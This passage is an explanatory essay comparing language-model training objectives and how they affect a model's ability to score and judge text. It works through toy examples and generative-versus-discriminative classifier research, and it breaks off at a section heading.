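# How the pretraining objective shapes a model's ability to evaluate rather than produce

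## Producing, scoring and judging

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most current models learn to do this by predicting what comes next at each point in a very large body of writing. People also use these models to evaluate text, including to grade answers, compare drafts, check proofs and produce the scores that developers use to train other models. Prediction looks like much better practice for writing than for evaluating, which raises the question of whether it makes a model a worse judge than some other kind of training would.

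### Tokens, probabilities and the stages of training

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text. In this sense a model defines a probability distribution over every text it could write.

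In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in web pages, books and other writing, often trillions of tokens in total. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game from Claude Shannon's early work on information, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each wrong guess. Post-training is everything that follows: instruction tuning on requests paired with good responses, preference alignment on pairs of responses from which a person or another model has picked the preferred one, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference alignment and reinforcement learning both train the model using judgments of responses. A finished assistant's skill at judging may therefore owe much to post-training, and testing the assistant alone cannot show how much.

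### Five ways to train

Next-token (autoregressive) training takes a real text and penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.44 adds 0.82 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.08 adds 2.53. The context for each prediction is always the real text, even if the model favoured a wrong token earlier. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calls this practice by its standard name, teacher forcing.

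Masked training hides tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin). BERT, the most widely used model of this kind, was trained with about 15 per cent of the tokens hidden. It predicts each hidden token separately, given the visible ones.

Diffusion training is a second form of denoising training, in which the model learns to repair a much wider range of damage. Masked diffusion for text hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from one to all of them, and trains the model to restore them. To write, the model starts from a fully hidden text and fills it in over several steps. For images, the damage is random noise, which the model learns to predict. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* describes a different design, an open model that begins with random placeholder tokens and refines 256 positions in parallel.

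In contrastive training, a model learns to tell real or matching examples from other examples, which may be artificial noise or real items in the wrong pairing. CLIP, a model of images and captions, for example, has to pick out the caption that belongs to an image from all the captions in the same batch. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that if the comparison examples are easy to spot, the model succeeds without learning much about the data.

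An energy-based model assigns each whole output a single number, its energy, which is lower for more plausible outputs. Turning energies into probabilities requires the partition function, a sum over all possible outputs that is usually too large to compute. One way to train such a model is to lower the energy of real examples and raise the energy of samples drawn from the model itself. Dai and Du fit the other four methods into the same framework, where the methods differ mostly in how they handle the partition function and sampling. A next-token model, for instance, normalises only over the vocabulary, one position at a time.

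### One multiplication, three operations

Two candidate answers to the question "What is 17 times 23?" are 391, which is right, and 381, which is wrong. Sampling draws an answer from the model. Scoring assigns a number to an existing answer, whoever wrote it. Judging decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two is better.

Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit. After the question, it gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9. After the 3, it gives 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.1. It gives the final 1 a probability of 0.95 after 39 and 0.9 after 38. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score of 0.684 for 391 and 0.081 for 381. Sampling from this model returns the right answer, 391, about two times in three, and 381 about one time in twelve. Turning the scores into a judgement requires a rule, such as "take the higher one" or "accept any answer that scores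 above a cut-off".

The way of taking a judgement from a model is its readout, and three are in common use. A rule applied to the model's probability for the text is the simplest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set a cut-off at one divided by the number of plausible errors, and class a text as valid if its probability is higher. If the plausible errors here are the 899 other three-digit numbers, the cut-off is about 0.0011, and the imaginary model accepts 391 and 381 alike. Had the rule been to compare the two, it would have picked the right one. (The cut-off serves a proof; nobody proposes it as a practical checker.)

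A model can also compare answers correctly when it has almost no chance of generating the right one. For example, a model that gave the correct answer, 391, two chances in a million and 381 one chance in a million would still rank the pair correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies models trained to give rewards through their own text probabilities, and proves that such a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. Its experiments show this on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once.

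A prompted verdict is instead the model's answer to a question such as "Is 381 the product of 17 and 23?", recorded either as a yes or no or as the probability it gives to "yes". In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ask such questions alongside the open-ended version and weight correct and incorrect candidates equally, so that a model that always agrees scores 50 per cent. They also point out that the choice of wrong candidate affects the difficulty, since "The capital of France is Banana" is much easier to reject than the same sentence with London. In the multiplication example, a model can reject 380 by its last digit, because 7 times 3 ends in 1, but it can't reject 381 that way. If the model may reason before it answers, as Davidson and colleagues instructed theirs to do, it can work out the product, and the verdict then partly measures its ability to multiply.

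To build a scalar reward model, developers add a small output layer that returns a single number, and train it on answers that people or programs have labelled or ranked. It might return 2.1 for the answer 391 and −0.7 for 381, where only the order matters. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes scalar reward models from prompted judges, which get no training for the task, and from generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference. If the new layer separates right answers from wrong ones well, the pretrained network must have held usable information, but pretraining alone may not have produced a judge, because the layer also learned from the labels.

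### The case against next-token training

The suspicion about next-token training can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Next-token training exercises prediction and never assessment.
2. The score it yields is a probability, and probability is not correctness.
3. Its material is written text in which nobody has marked the errors.
4. The resulting model processes text in one direction.
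5. So a model trained with another objective would be a better judge.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among other models, suggests one possible explanation of its results, that a generative objective rewards reproducing the training data "while only implicitly encouraging understanding". Teacher forcing is consistent with this, since models are never trained to find faults in their own answers during pretraining. But human writing contains many assessments, and to predict a marked exam paper, a bug report or a book review, a model has to predict the verdict too. The explanation would be weaker if models could learn to judge from plain statements, without training on explicit verdicts. Davidson and colleagues report something close to this. After fine-tuning only on sentences stating invented facts, models could verify those facts before they could produce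 them. However, these models had already been through post-training, so the experiment bears on how judgement extends to new facts and leaves open where the general ability to answer such questions came from.

Probability and correctness differ by definition. In the example, "391" and "The answer is 391" are equally correct but compete for the same probability. How much the two differ in practice needs evidence. The argument here would be stronger if wrong answers regularly scored higher than right ones of the same length and wording, and weaker if a model's error rate were closely tied to how well its scores separate valid texts from errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a link of this kind for pretrained models, whether or not they are trained on next-token prediction. Under their assumptions, the rate of errors in generated text is at least about twice the rate at which the cut-off readout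 misclassifies texts, so a model that seldom errs must also classify well. But half the texts in their classification test are valid and half are errors picked at random, which are rarely the most plausible errors. The imaginary model above could easily pass that test and still accept the wrong answer 381.

Test results also depend on the kind of question. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, the sort that tend to appear only once in the training data, but find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. So a test on multiplication and a test on strangers' birthdays could easily support opposite conclusions about the same model.

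The complaint about unmarked errors is precise in the setting of Kalai and colleagues, where learning to classify validity requires a training set with every response labeled valid or error, and pretraining supplies only the valid ones. If the lack of labeled errors harms judging, models should keep accepting falsehoods that no text contradicts. Davidson and colleagues observed this when they retrained models on facts whose answers had changed. The models switched to producing the new answer but still confirmed both the old and the new. The evidence would be stronger if adding labeled errors, without changing the objective, sharply improved judging. A model that rejected unfamiliar errors after training only on correct text would be evidence against this explanation. That might be possible because probabilities sum to one, so raising the true token's probability lowers the total probability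 of the others.

This premise concerns the data at least as much as the objective. Masked and diffusion models learn from the same text, which isn't marked as right or wrong. Contrastive training includes negative examples, but a mismatched caption is very different from a wrong answer to a multiplication problem.

*Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objection to left-to-right generation, that it commits a model to early choices it can hardly revisit. This is a problem for writing, but a model that judges receives the finished text, and if it gives its verdict after the question and answer, it can use every token of both. However, it can't recompute its internal representation of "17 times 23" in light of the "381" that follows. Researchers could test whether this limitation matters by keeping the objective, data and size fixed and changing only which tokens the network can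 attend to. A simpler test would be to repeat the question after the answer. A clear improvement would support the claim that left-to-right processing hinders evaluation, but it would also show that the cause is the direction of attention, which is a separate design choice from predicting tokens. If nothing changed, the claim would have little support.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because the rival objectives may have equal or worse faults. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) argues for energy scores because next-token training normalises each step independently, and so captures short-range consistency without explicitly optimising the coherence of a whole chain of reasoning. One could test a claim like this by training two models with different objectives but the same data, compute, size and post-training, and using the same readout to get judgements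 from both. The result would support the conclusion if the model trained on the rival objective judged better. It would count against the conclusion if the two models tied, or if the advantage disappeared once the next-token model had the same negative examples or the same two-way attention.

Such comparisons are hard to find. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, matched a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple stories, 20,000 training steps and identical hardware, but measured training speed and the fluency and variety of the output, not judging. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) does measure judging, and its judges include DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the next-token model that Google converted into DiffusionGemma. The conversion used fewer than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.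 Both models' abilities therefore come mainly from the same next-token pretraining, so comparing them would not settle how a diffusion model trained from scratch would judge.

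## Generative and discriminative classifiers

Controlled comparisons are easier to find for classification, a simpler kind of judgement that sorts texts or images into a fixed set of classes. Deciding whether a film review is positive has the same form as deciding whether an answer is correct, since both assign a label to an input. Statisticians have compared two ways of building classifiers since the 1970s. One relies on a model of the inputs, and a language model is a model of this kind.

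### Bayes' rule as a classifier

A discriminative classifier models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the class $y$ given the input $x$. Its training loss depends on the class and on nothing else. A generative classifier models $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given the class, along with the prior $p(y)$, which is how common the class is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

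$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the class with the highest $\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$.

Suppose a language model gives a review a log-probability of −12.1 with the label "positive" in front of it and −13.5 with the label "negative". The difference is 1.4, so the review is $e^{1.4}$, or about 4.06, times as probable under "positive". If the two classes are equally common, the posterior probability of "positive" is 4.06 / 5.06, or about 0.80. If only one review in five is positive, the prior odds of 1 to 4 almost cancel the evidence, and the posterior falls to about 0.50. A longer review would have a much lower log-probability under both labels, but only the difference matters. Comparing labels this way avoids much of the problem with raw probability, where two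 wordings of the same answer, such as "391" and "The answer is 391", split the probability between them.

A next-token model can provide either kind of classifier, depending on where the label goes, because the joint probability factorises in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

When the label $y$ comes before the text $x$, next-token training learns $p(x \mid y)$, and classifying a text takes one pass through the network for each label. If the label comes after the text, the model learns $p(x)$ from the text and $p(y \mid x)$ from the label, so it can classify in a single pass. A model prompted to judge an answer gives its verdict after the answer, so the judgment has the form of a discriminative classifier even though the model learned by predicting text.

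The statistician Vladimir Vapnik made the classic objection to the generative approach when he advised researchers to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Predicting every word of a review is a far more general problem than judging whether the reviewer liked the film. The suspicion about next-token training is much the same objection, applied to larger models.

### Few labels and many

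Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, examined that advice using two simple classifiers. Naive Bayes, the generative one, counts how often each feature, such as the word "dull", appears in each class, then multiplies the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent within a class. Logistic regression, the discriminative one, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum into a probability. For yes-or-no features, naive Bayes also reduces to a weighted sum, so the two methods differ only in how they set the weights.

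With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error that any weighted sum can achieve. Naive Bayes can at best equal it, and does worse if the independence assumption pushes the weights to the wrong values. But naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with fewer labelled examples. With $n$ features, it may need only on the order of $\log n$ examples, while logistic regression needs on the order of $n$. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies $n$ by 1,000 but only doubles $\log n$.

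The logarithm comes from the counting. After $m$ examples, the chance that any one of the estimated probabilities is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most about $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. Naive Bayes makes about $2n$ such estimates, each without reference to the others, so the chance that at least one is off is at most about $4n\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. Keeping this below a small number $\delta$ takes roughly

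$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

examples. Accurate estimates are not quite enough, though, because small errors in many features could add up and flip the decision. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that neither class is vanishingly rare and that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a class. They also need the total evidence to be rarely close to a tie. That holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features are not too strongly correlated.

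They then ran both methods on 15 small public datasets. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as the number grew. The exceptions were mostly datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up.

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and found this pattern of two regimes less dependable. It appeared in all eight datasets with continuous features but in only three of the seven with discrete ones. When they replaced the continuous version of naive Bayes with a generative classifier that allows features to be correlated, the pattern appeared in only six of the eight continuous datasets. They also simulated data from known distributions. The generative classifier did best at every training size they tried when the data met its assumptions.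 When the data badly violated them, logistic regression generally did better, and the generative classifier had no convincing advantage even on small training sets. They concluded that the choice depends on how much one trusts the model of the inputs, and that results for naive Bayes may not extend to generative classifiers in general.

That last objection matters most for language models. The proof works because naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, by counting. In a neural network that predicts text, nearly every parameter affects nearly every prediction, so the argument for order $\log n$ does not apply.

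In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the result from two classes to any fixed number. The original proof unrealistically had logistic regression minimise the count of training errors directly, so they replaced that step with the smooth loss that people use in practice. Their proof needs an extra assumption, that a linear classifier is already close to the best possible one. This is plausible when the features come from a large pretrained network, so they tested the theory on seven pretrained vision models and two sets of labelled images. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster in every case, but it beat logistic regression on small samples in only about half of them, mostly with models that had learned from labelled or captioned images. Learning faster therefore does not guarantee being more accurate at any given number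 of labels, even with a strong pretrained network.

### One model, three ways to fit it

*An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators* (Liang and Jordan, 2008) compares three training criteria for the same model. Each criterion raises the probability of an observed input and its labels relative to a different set of alternatives. In generative training, the alternatives are all other combinations of input and labels. In discriminative training, they are only the other labellings of the same input. In pseudolikelihood, they are only the labellings that differ in one place, such as a sentence's grammatical tags with a single tag changed. Masked training resembles pseudolikelihood because it predicts hidden tokens from the ones around them. But masked training predicts parts of the text itself, whereas Liang and Jordan's pseudolikelihood takes the input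 as given and predicts only the labels.

In their theory, the ranking depends on whether the model family contains the true distribution. If it does, generative training has the lowest error in large samples, because the inputs also carry information about the parameters. In their example with two binary variables, its average excess loss from limited data is a quarter lower than that of discriminative training. If the family does not contain the true distribution, discriminative training converges faster, and to a better model. Its excess loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples, while that of generative training generally shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Pseudolikelihood never outperforms full discriminative training in this theory, although it takes less computation.

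They checked this by tagging the words of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with parts of speech, using a simple model that links each tag to its word and to the next tag. After training on 38,000 sentences, accuracy was 93.5 per cent with the generative criterion, 95.6 with the discriminative one and 95.5 with pseudolikelihood. They then drew 1,000 artificial training sentences from the fitted generative model, which guaranteed that the model family was correct. This time the generative criterion was the most accurate, at 89.8 per cent, and the discriminative one the least, at 87.9. Pseudolikelihood reached 89.1 per cent, although the theory, which describes very large samples, ranks it last.

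Vapnik's advice is therefore good when the model of the inputs is poor, but it can be bad when that model is accurate. Modern language models fit text far better than a chain of grammatical tags does. This weakens the old case against modelling the input but doesn't refute it, because even a small mismatch between the model and the text can hurt classification once labels are plentiful.

### Neural networks that classify text

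In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) found the two regimes in networks that read one word at a time. Their generative classifier predicted each word of a document from the class and the words before it. With all the training data, the discriminative network was more accurate on all six datasets. On five-star Yelp reviews it scored 59.6 per cent, against 52.7 for a generative network that shared most of its parameters across classes. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative network was more accurate in almost every case on every dataset except AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories.

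The generative approach had two other advantages. When Yogatama and colleagues introduced the classes one at a time, without going back to earlier ones, the discriminative network learned to give everything the newest label, and its accuracy on AG News fell to 40.5 per cent. Separate generative models for each class stayed at 90.7 per cent, because adding a class does not change the existing models. A generative classifier also gives a probability for the input as a whole, which tended to be lower for stories on a topic absent from training. That could help a judge notice unfamiliar material, though an unfamiliar topic is not an error. The generative classifier took longer to train, at about two hours on the smallest dataset compared with 20 minutes for the discriminative network.

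The widest comparison of training objectives for text classification is *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 2,835 experiments with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The experiments tested every combination of five methods, nine datasets, seven amounts of training data, three model sizes and three random seeds. Every model started from scratch, so pretraining could not affect the comparison. The datasets covered sentiment, emotion, news topics and hate speech.

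The discriminative method was an encoder, which has attention in both directions and an output layer for the label. A masked model and a diffusion model classified a text by filling in a blank after the words "The label is". The other two methods were next-token models, one with the label before the text and one with the label after it. The measure was weighted F1, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses for each class, then averages across classes in proportion to their size.

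With one layer, every method was close to chance on small samples, and only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. With six layers, the diffusion model did best on small samples across all the datasets, and the encoder overtook it on larger ones. With 12 layers, the diffusion model and the label-first next-token model both beat the encoder when labels were scarce, and the masked model beat every other method when labels were plentiful. The old rule that discriminative training is better with enough data therefore did not hold for the largest models.

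Kasa and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. A network that predicts both the text and the label must learn two tasks, and a very small network may lack the capacity for both. In a larger network, learning to predict the text can act as built-in pretraining that helps it predict the label. If so, modelling the text as well as the label should hurt classification most in small models, which counts against a general claim that next-token training leaves large models unable to judge.

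The position of the label also affected the next-token models. Putting the label before the text gave better and less variable results on small samples, while putting it after the text gave better results on large ones. The familiar pattern of two regimes therefore appears within a single objective, and choosing between $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ is partly a matter of how to arrange the training text.

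Many uses of a judge depend on its stated confidence as well as its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are correct. On a five-level sentiment dataset, the 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, and the masked model came close only with a lot of data. With few labels, the label-first next-token model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues could not measure the diffusion model's calibration because the version they used gave no graded probabilities. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

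They also damaged the test inputs by either deleting tokens or replacing them with random ones. For the 12-layer models, the table gives the average share of tokens, across the datasets, that they had to damage before the score fell by 10 per cent.

| Method | Deleted tokens | Replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Next-token, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
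| Next-token, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model was the most robust, perhaps because it was trained on a much wider range of text damage than the masked model. Both models were trained to repair damaged text, but the masked model was the most fragile of the five when tokens were missing, so denoising alone does not explain robustness.

The experiments do not completely isolate the effect of the objective. The masked model and the encoder shared an architecture, but the next-token models could attend only to earlier tokens. The encoder trained for 30 passes through the data, the masked model for 200 and the next-token models for up to 100. The masked model's lead over the next-token models could therefore be partly due to two-way attention or longer training.

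### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model for images has no blank in which to write a label, so it needs another readout. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) supplied one, the diffusion classifier. By Bayes' rule, the classifier needs $p(x \mid y)$ for each candidate label, but a diffusion model cannot compute this exactly. Its training loss is closely related to a lower bound on the log-probability, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) uses that bound as a substitute. Up to weighting and a constant,

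$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is the image after adding noise at level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's guess at the noise when its input includes the label $y$. The procedure adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each label, repeats this with other noise samples and levels, and picks the label with the lowest average error. The idea is that knowing the right label should make the noise easier to separate from the picture.

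Suppose a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, is tested against the correct label and "Samoyed". With one noise sample, the errors might be 0.310 for the correct label and 0.318 for the wrong one. With another, they might be 0.452 and 0.459. Changing the noise moves the error by about 0.14, while changing the label moves it by less than 0.01. If each label were tested with a different noise sample, the difference between their errors would mostly reflect the noise. Using the same noise for both labels makes the difference much steadier, as the 2023 experiments on these two breeds showed.

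The method is slow because it requires repeated evaluations for every candidate class, which the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) lists as its main drawback. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) uses 50 noise levels, so choosing among ten labels takes 500 predictions. It compares this method with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder but processes the image only once before matching it against the labels. Denoising training thus produces a usable classifier without a classification loss, but classifying an image this way takes far more computation than with a contrastive model.

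### Shortcuts

A discriminative classifier may learn whatever separates the classes most easily. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background. Researchers detect this with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

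Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks of this general type, training every model from scratch. On Waterbirds, a diffusion classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4 per cent, against 32.2 for standard discriminative training, and it was also more accurate on ordinary test images, at 96.8 against 88.8. On cell images from a hospital absent from the training data, its accuracy was 90.8 per cent, against 78.3.

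Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each model still has to learn after it finds a shortcut. If the background gives the right label for most bird pictures, the discriminative loss on those pictures drops towards zero and they stop affecting the weights, whereas a generative model still has to account for the bird. In their measurements on text, the training signal from typical examples soon faded in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one.

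A generative classifier can still rely on the wrong features. Li and colleagues simulated data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time, and over a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier became worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and difficult cases. The generative approach favours features that vary little within a class, which helps only if those features are the reliable ones.

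The image results also don't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the network. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better, but they were still a different type of network from the diffusion model.

The only text benchmark, CivilComments, tests whether a classifier can identify toxic online comments. Comments are grouped by the kinds of people they mention, because a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The generative classifier was a next-token model with the label placed before the comment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3 to 61.4 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6 to 79.8. A discriminative classifier trained on rebalanced data reached 58.1 per cent in the worst group and 90.1 overall, which most users would probably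 prefer.

A further test on the same comments gives better evidence about objectives, because it used a single architecture of a fixed size. Trained only to predict the label, the network scored 91.4 per cent overall and 35.7 per cent in the worst group. Trained to predict the text and then the label, it scored 91.7 and 35.4. Trained with the label first, it scored 79.8 and 61.4. Learning to predict the text made little difference when the label came last. Using the probability of the text under each label, as the label-first version did, raised accuracy in the worst group but lowered it overall.

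### When the classes are "correct" and "incorrect"

All these classifiers learned from labelled examples, which pretraining doesn't provide. To judge the answer 381 to "What is 17 times 23?" by Bayes' rule, a model needs the probability of 381 among correct answers and among incorrect ones. A pretrained model gives only the probability of 381 as a continuation of the question.

The cut-off in Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that every error is equally likely. It amounts to Bayes' rule with equal priors, with the pretrained model's distribution standing in for that of correct answers. For 381, the imaginary model's probability is 0.081 and the probability under "incorrect" is about 0.0011, so the posterior for "correct" is about 0.99. If 381 were instead a common slip that made up 30 per cent of real wrong answers, the posterior would drop to 0.081 / 0.381, or about 0.21, and the classifier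 would reject 381. The pretrained model is the same in both calculations, so the difference is due entirely to the distribution of errors, which has to come from examples of errors or from assumptions about them.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a classifier of nearly this form in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model learned the probability of the second sentence given the first sentence and the label, just as a generative judge would learn the probability of an answer given the question and the verdict. With 20 labelled examples per class on a standard dataset, it scored 45.6 per cent, against 37.3 for BERT. BERT scored higher with 500 examples per class (70.1 against 60.6) and with all the data (90.6 against 82.2). The generative model's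 lead with 20 examples is impressive because BERT had large-scale masked pretraining, but the generative model also had a final round of discriminative tuning.

The task also suited the generative approach because, for some of the datasets, people wrote the second sentence after receiving the first sentence and a label, so the model imitated the process that produced the data. Wrong answers to mathematics problems come from slips and misunderstandings rather than from a request to be wrong, and these errors may be much harder to model.

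The results on sample size apply where labels exist, as when developers train a reward model, and do not directly show how much judging ability a model could pick up in pretraining. The evidence on shortcuts may carry over more readily, because a model prompted for a verdict predicts a label from the input, as did the network that scored 35.4 per cent in the worst group. Such a judge could learn to use length or a confident tone as a sign of quality, although these experiments did not test verdicts on answers.

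The tasks also differ in how the evidence is spread through the text. Words that signal a positive review or a sports story tend to occur throughout, and naive Bayes needs a fixed share of the features to be informative in order to learn quickly. A long proof can be wrong because of one incorrect sign, even if every other token matches a correct proof.

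## What each objective lets a model score and sample

During next-token pretraining, the model only scores existing text and generates none. So if a next-token model judges text poorly, the reason cannot be that it practised only writing. A more likely cause is the kind of score it learned to give.

Models trained on other objectives produce different kinds of score, which take different amounts of computation. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in a text, and a pass is one run of the network over the text.

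| Model | Score for a finished text | Passes to score | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | Exact log-probability | 1 | Exact, one token at a time |
| Next-token with hidden reasoning | Estimated probability of the answer | Many | Exact, after writing the reasoning |
| Masked | Pseudolikelihood, which is not a probability | $T$ | Approximate, by redrawing tokens over and over |
| Masked diffusion | Estimated lower bound on the log-probability | Many | Approximate when it fills in several tokens at once |
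| Energy-based | Exact energy, but no probability | 1 | Approximate and slow |
| Contrastive | Exact score relative to the comparison examples | 1 | None, so someone must supply the candidates |

### A language with four texts

The differences are easiest to follow in a tiny language whose only texts are aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose an energy-based model gives them rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1. A reward is an energy with its sign reversed, so higher means more plausible. Turning rewards into probabilities means raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total, which is the partition function:

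$$Z = e^2 + e^0 + e^1 + e^1 = 7.39 + 1 + 2.72 + 2.72 = 13.83$$

The probabilities are 0.534 for aa, 0.072 for ab, and 0.197 each for ba and bb.

Four terms are easy to add up, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to add up. A next-token model instead sums over the vocabulary once per position, which takes only a million terms for 20 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments instead of in one huge payment at the end.

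Ranking two answers to the same question doesn't require the partition function, because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. The text aa is $e^{2-1}$, or 2.72, times as probable as ba, whatever $Z$ is. But each question has its own partition function, so scores for different questions can't be compared as probabilities. An answer with a reward of 2 is probable if the alternatives get 0 or 1, but very improbable if many alternatives get 5. A developer who wants to accept every answer above a fixed probability therefore has to estimate the partition function for each question.

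Energy-based models come closest, of the models in the table that can generate text, to being able only to evaluate it. Sampling from one usually means starting with some text, making small random changes and favouring those that lower the energy. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, point out that such procedures are hard to run in parallel and that in practice nobody runs them long enough to get independent samples.

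### Next-token models

A next-token model that matches the four-text language assigns a probability of 0.607 to "a" as the first token and 0.881 to "a" as the second token, given the first. The product is 0.534, the exact probability of "aa". When the text is complete, the network can compute the predictions for all positions at once, each from the tokens before it. When generating text, it has to draw each token before it can predict the next. Scoring a 500-token answer therefore takes one pass, while writing it takes 500.

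The exact score applies only to whole texts and their beginnings, which is enough to score an answer someone already has. It doesn't directly give the probability that a text ends in the word "love", an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025). Computing that exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way. A model can fill in one blank in the middle of a sentence, but this is inefficient because it has to score the sentence once for every word in the vocabulary. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable text can also be hard, even when every next-token probability is easy to compute.

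Critics of next-token models often object that errors compound. If each new token has a 1 per cent chance of being an irreparable mistake, a 100-token text has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Miranda treats this argument as a motivation for energy-based models and not as a theorem, because real errors aren't independent and models can often recover from them. The objection applies to writing a text and not to scoring a finished one, as does the objection that models are bound by their early choices.

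### Masked models and pseudolikelihood

One way to score a text with a masked model is to hide each token in turn and multiply the probabilities of the right ones, which gives the pseudolikelihood:

$$\mathrm{PL}(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

Here $x_{-j}$ is the text without its token at position $j$. Even a masked model that predicted every token's probability correctly would give the four texts pseudolikelihoods of 0.644 for aa, 0.032 for ab, 0.134 for ba and 0.366 for bb. These add up to 1.18, so they can't be probabilities. The pseudolikelihood of bb is also 2.7 times that of ba, although the two texts are equally probable. This is because the two tokens of bb make each other easy to guess, and the pseudolikelihood counts that help twice.

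This could matter when a text repeats a mistake. Suppose an answer reads "17 times 23 is 381, so the answer is 381". When either 381 is hidden, the model can copy it from the other, so the error may barely lower the pseudolikelihood. A next-token model has to predict the first 381 before seeing the second, so its score includes the full penalty for the error.

Dai and Du explain that pseudolikelihood is not even a bound on the true likelihood. It is better justified as a training method, because with unlimited data it recovers the right distribution, provided that every text has some chance of occurring. But the model sees all the other tokens when it predicts each one, so training concentrates on local patterns and can need a lot of data to capture how distant parts of a text depend on each other. To sample, the model cycles through the text, hiding and redrawing one token at a time.

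### Diffusion models and their noisy scores

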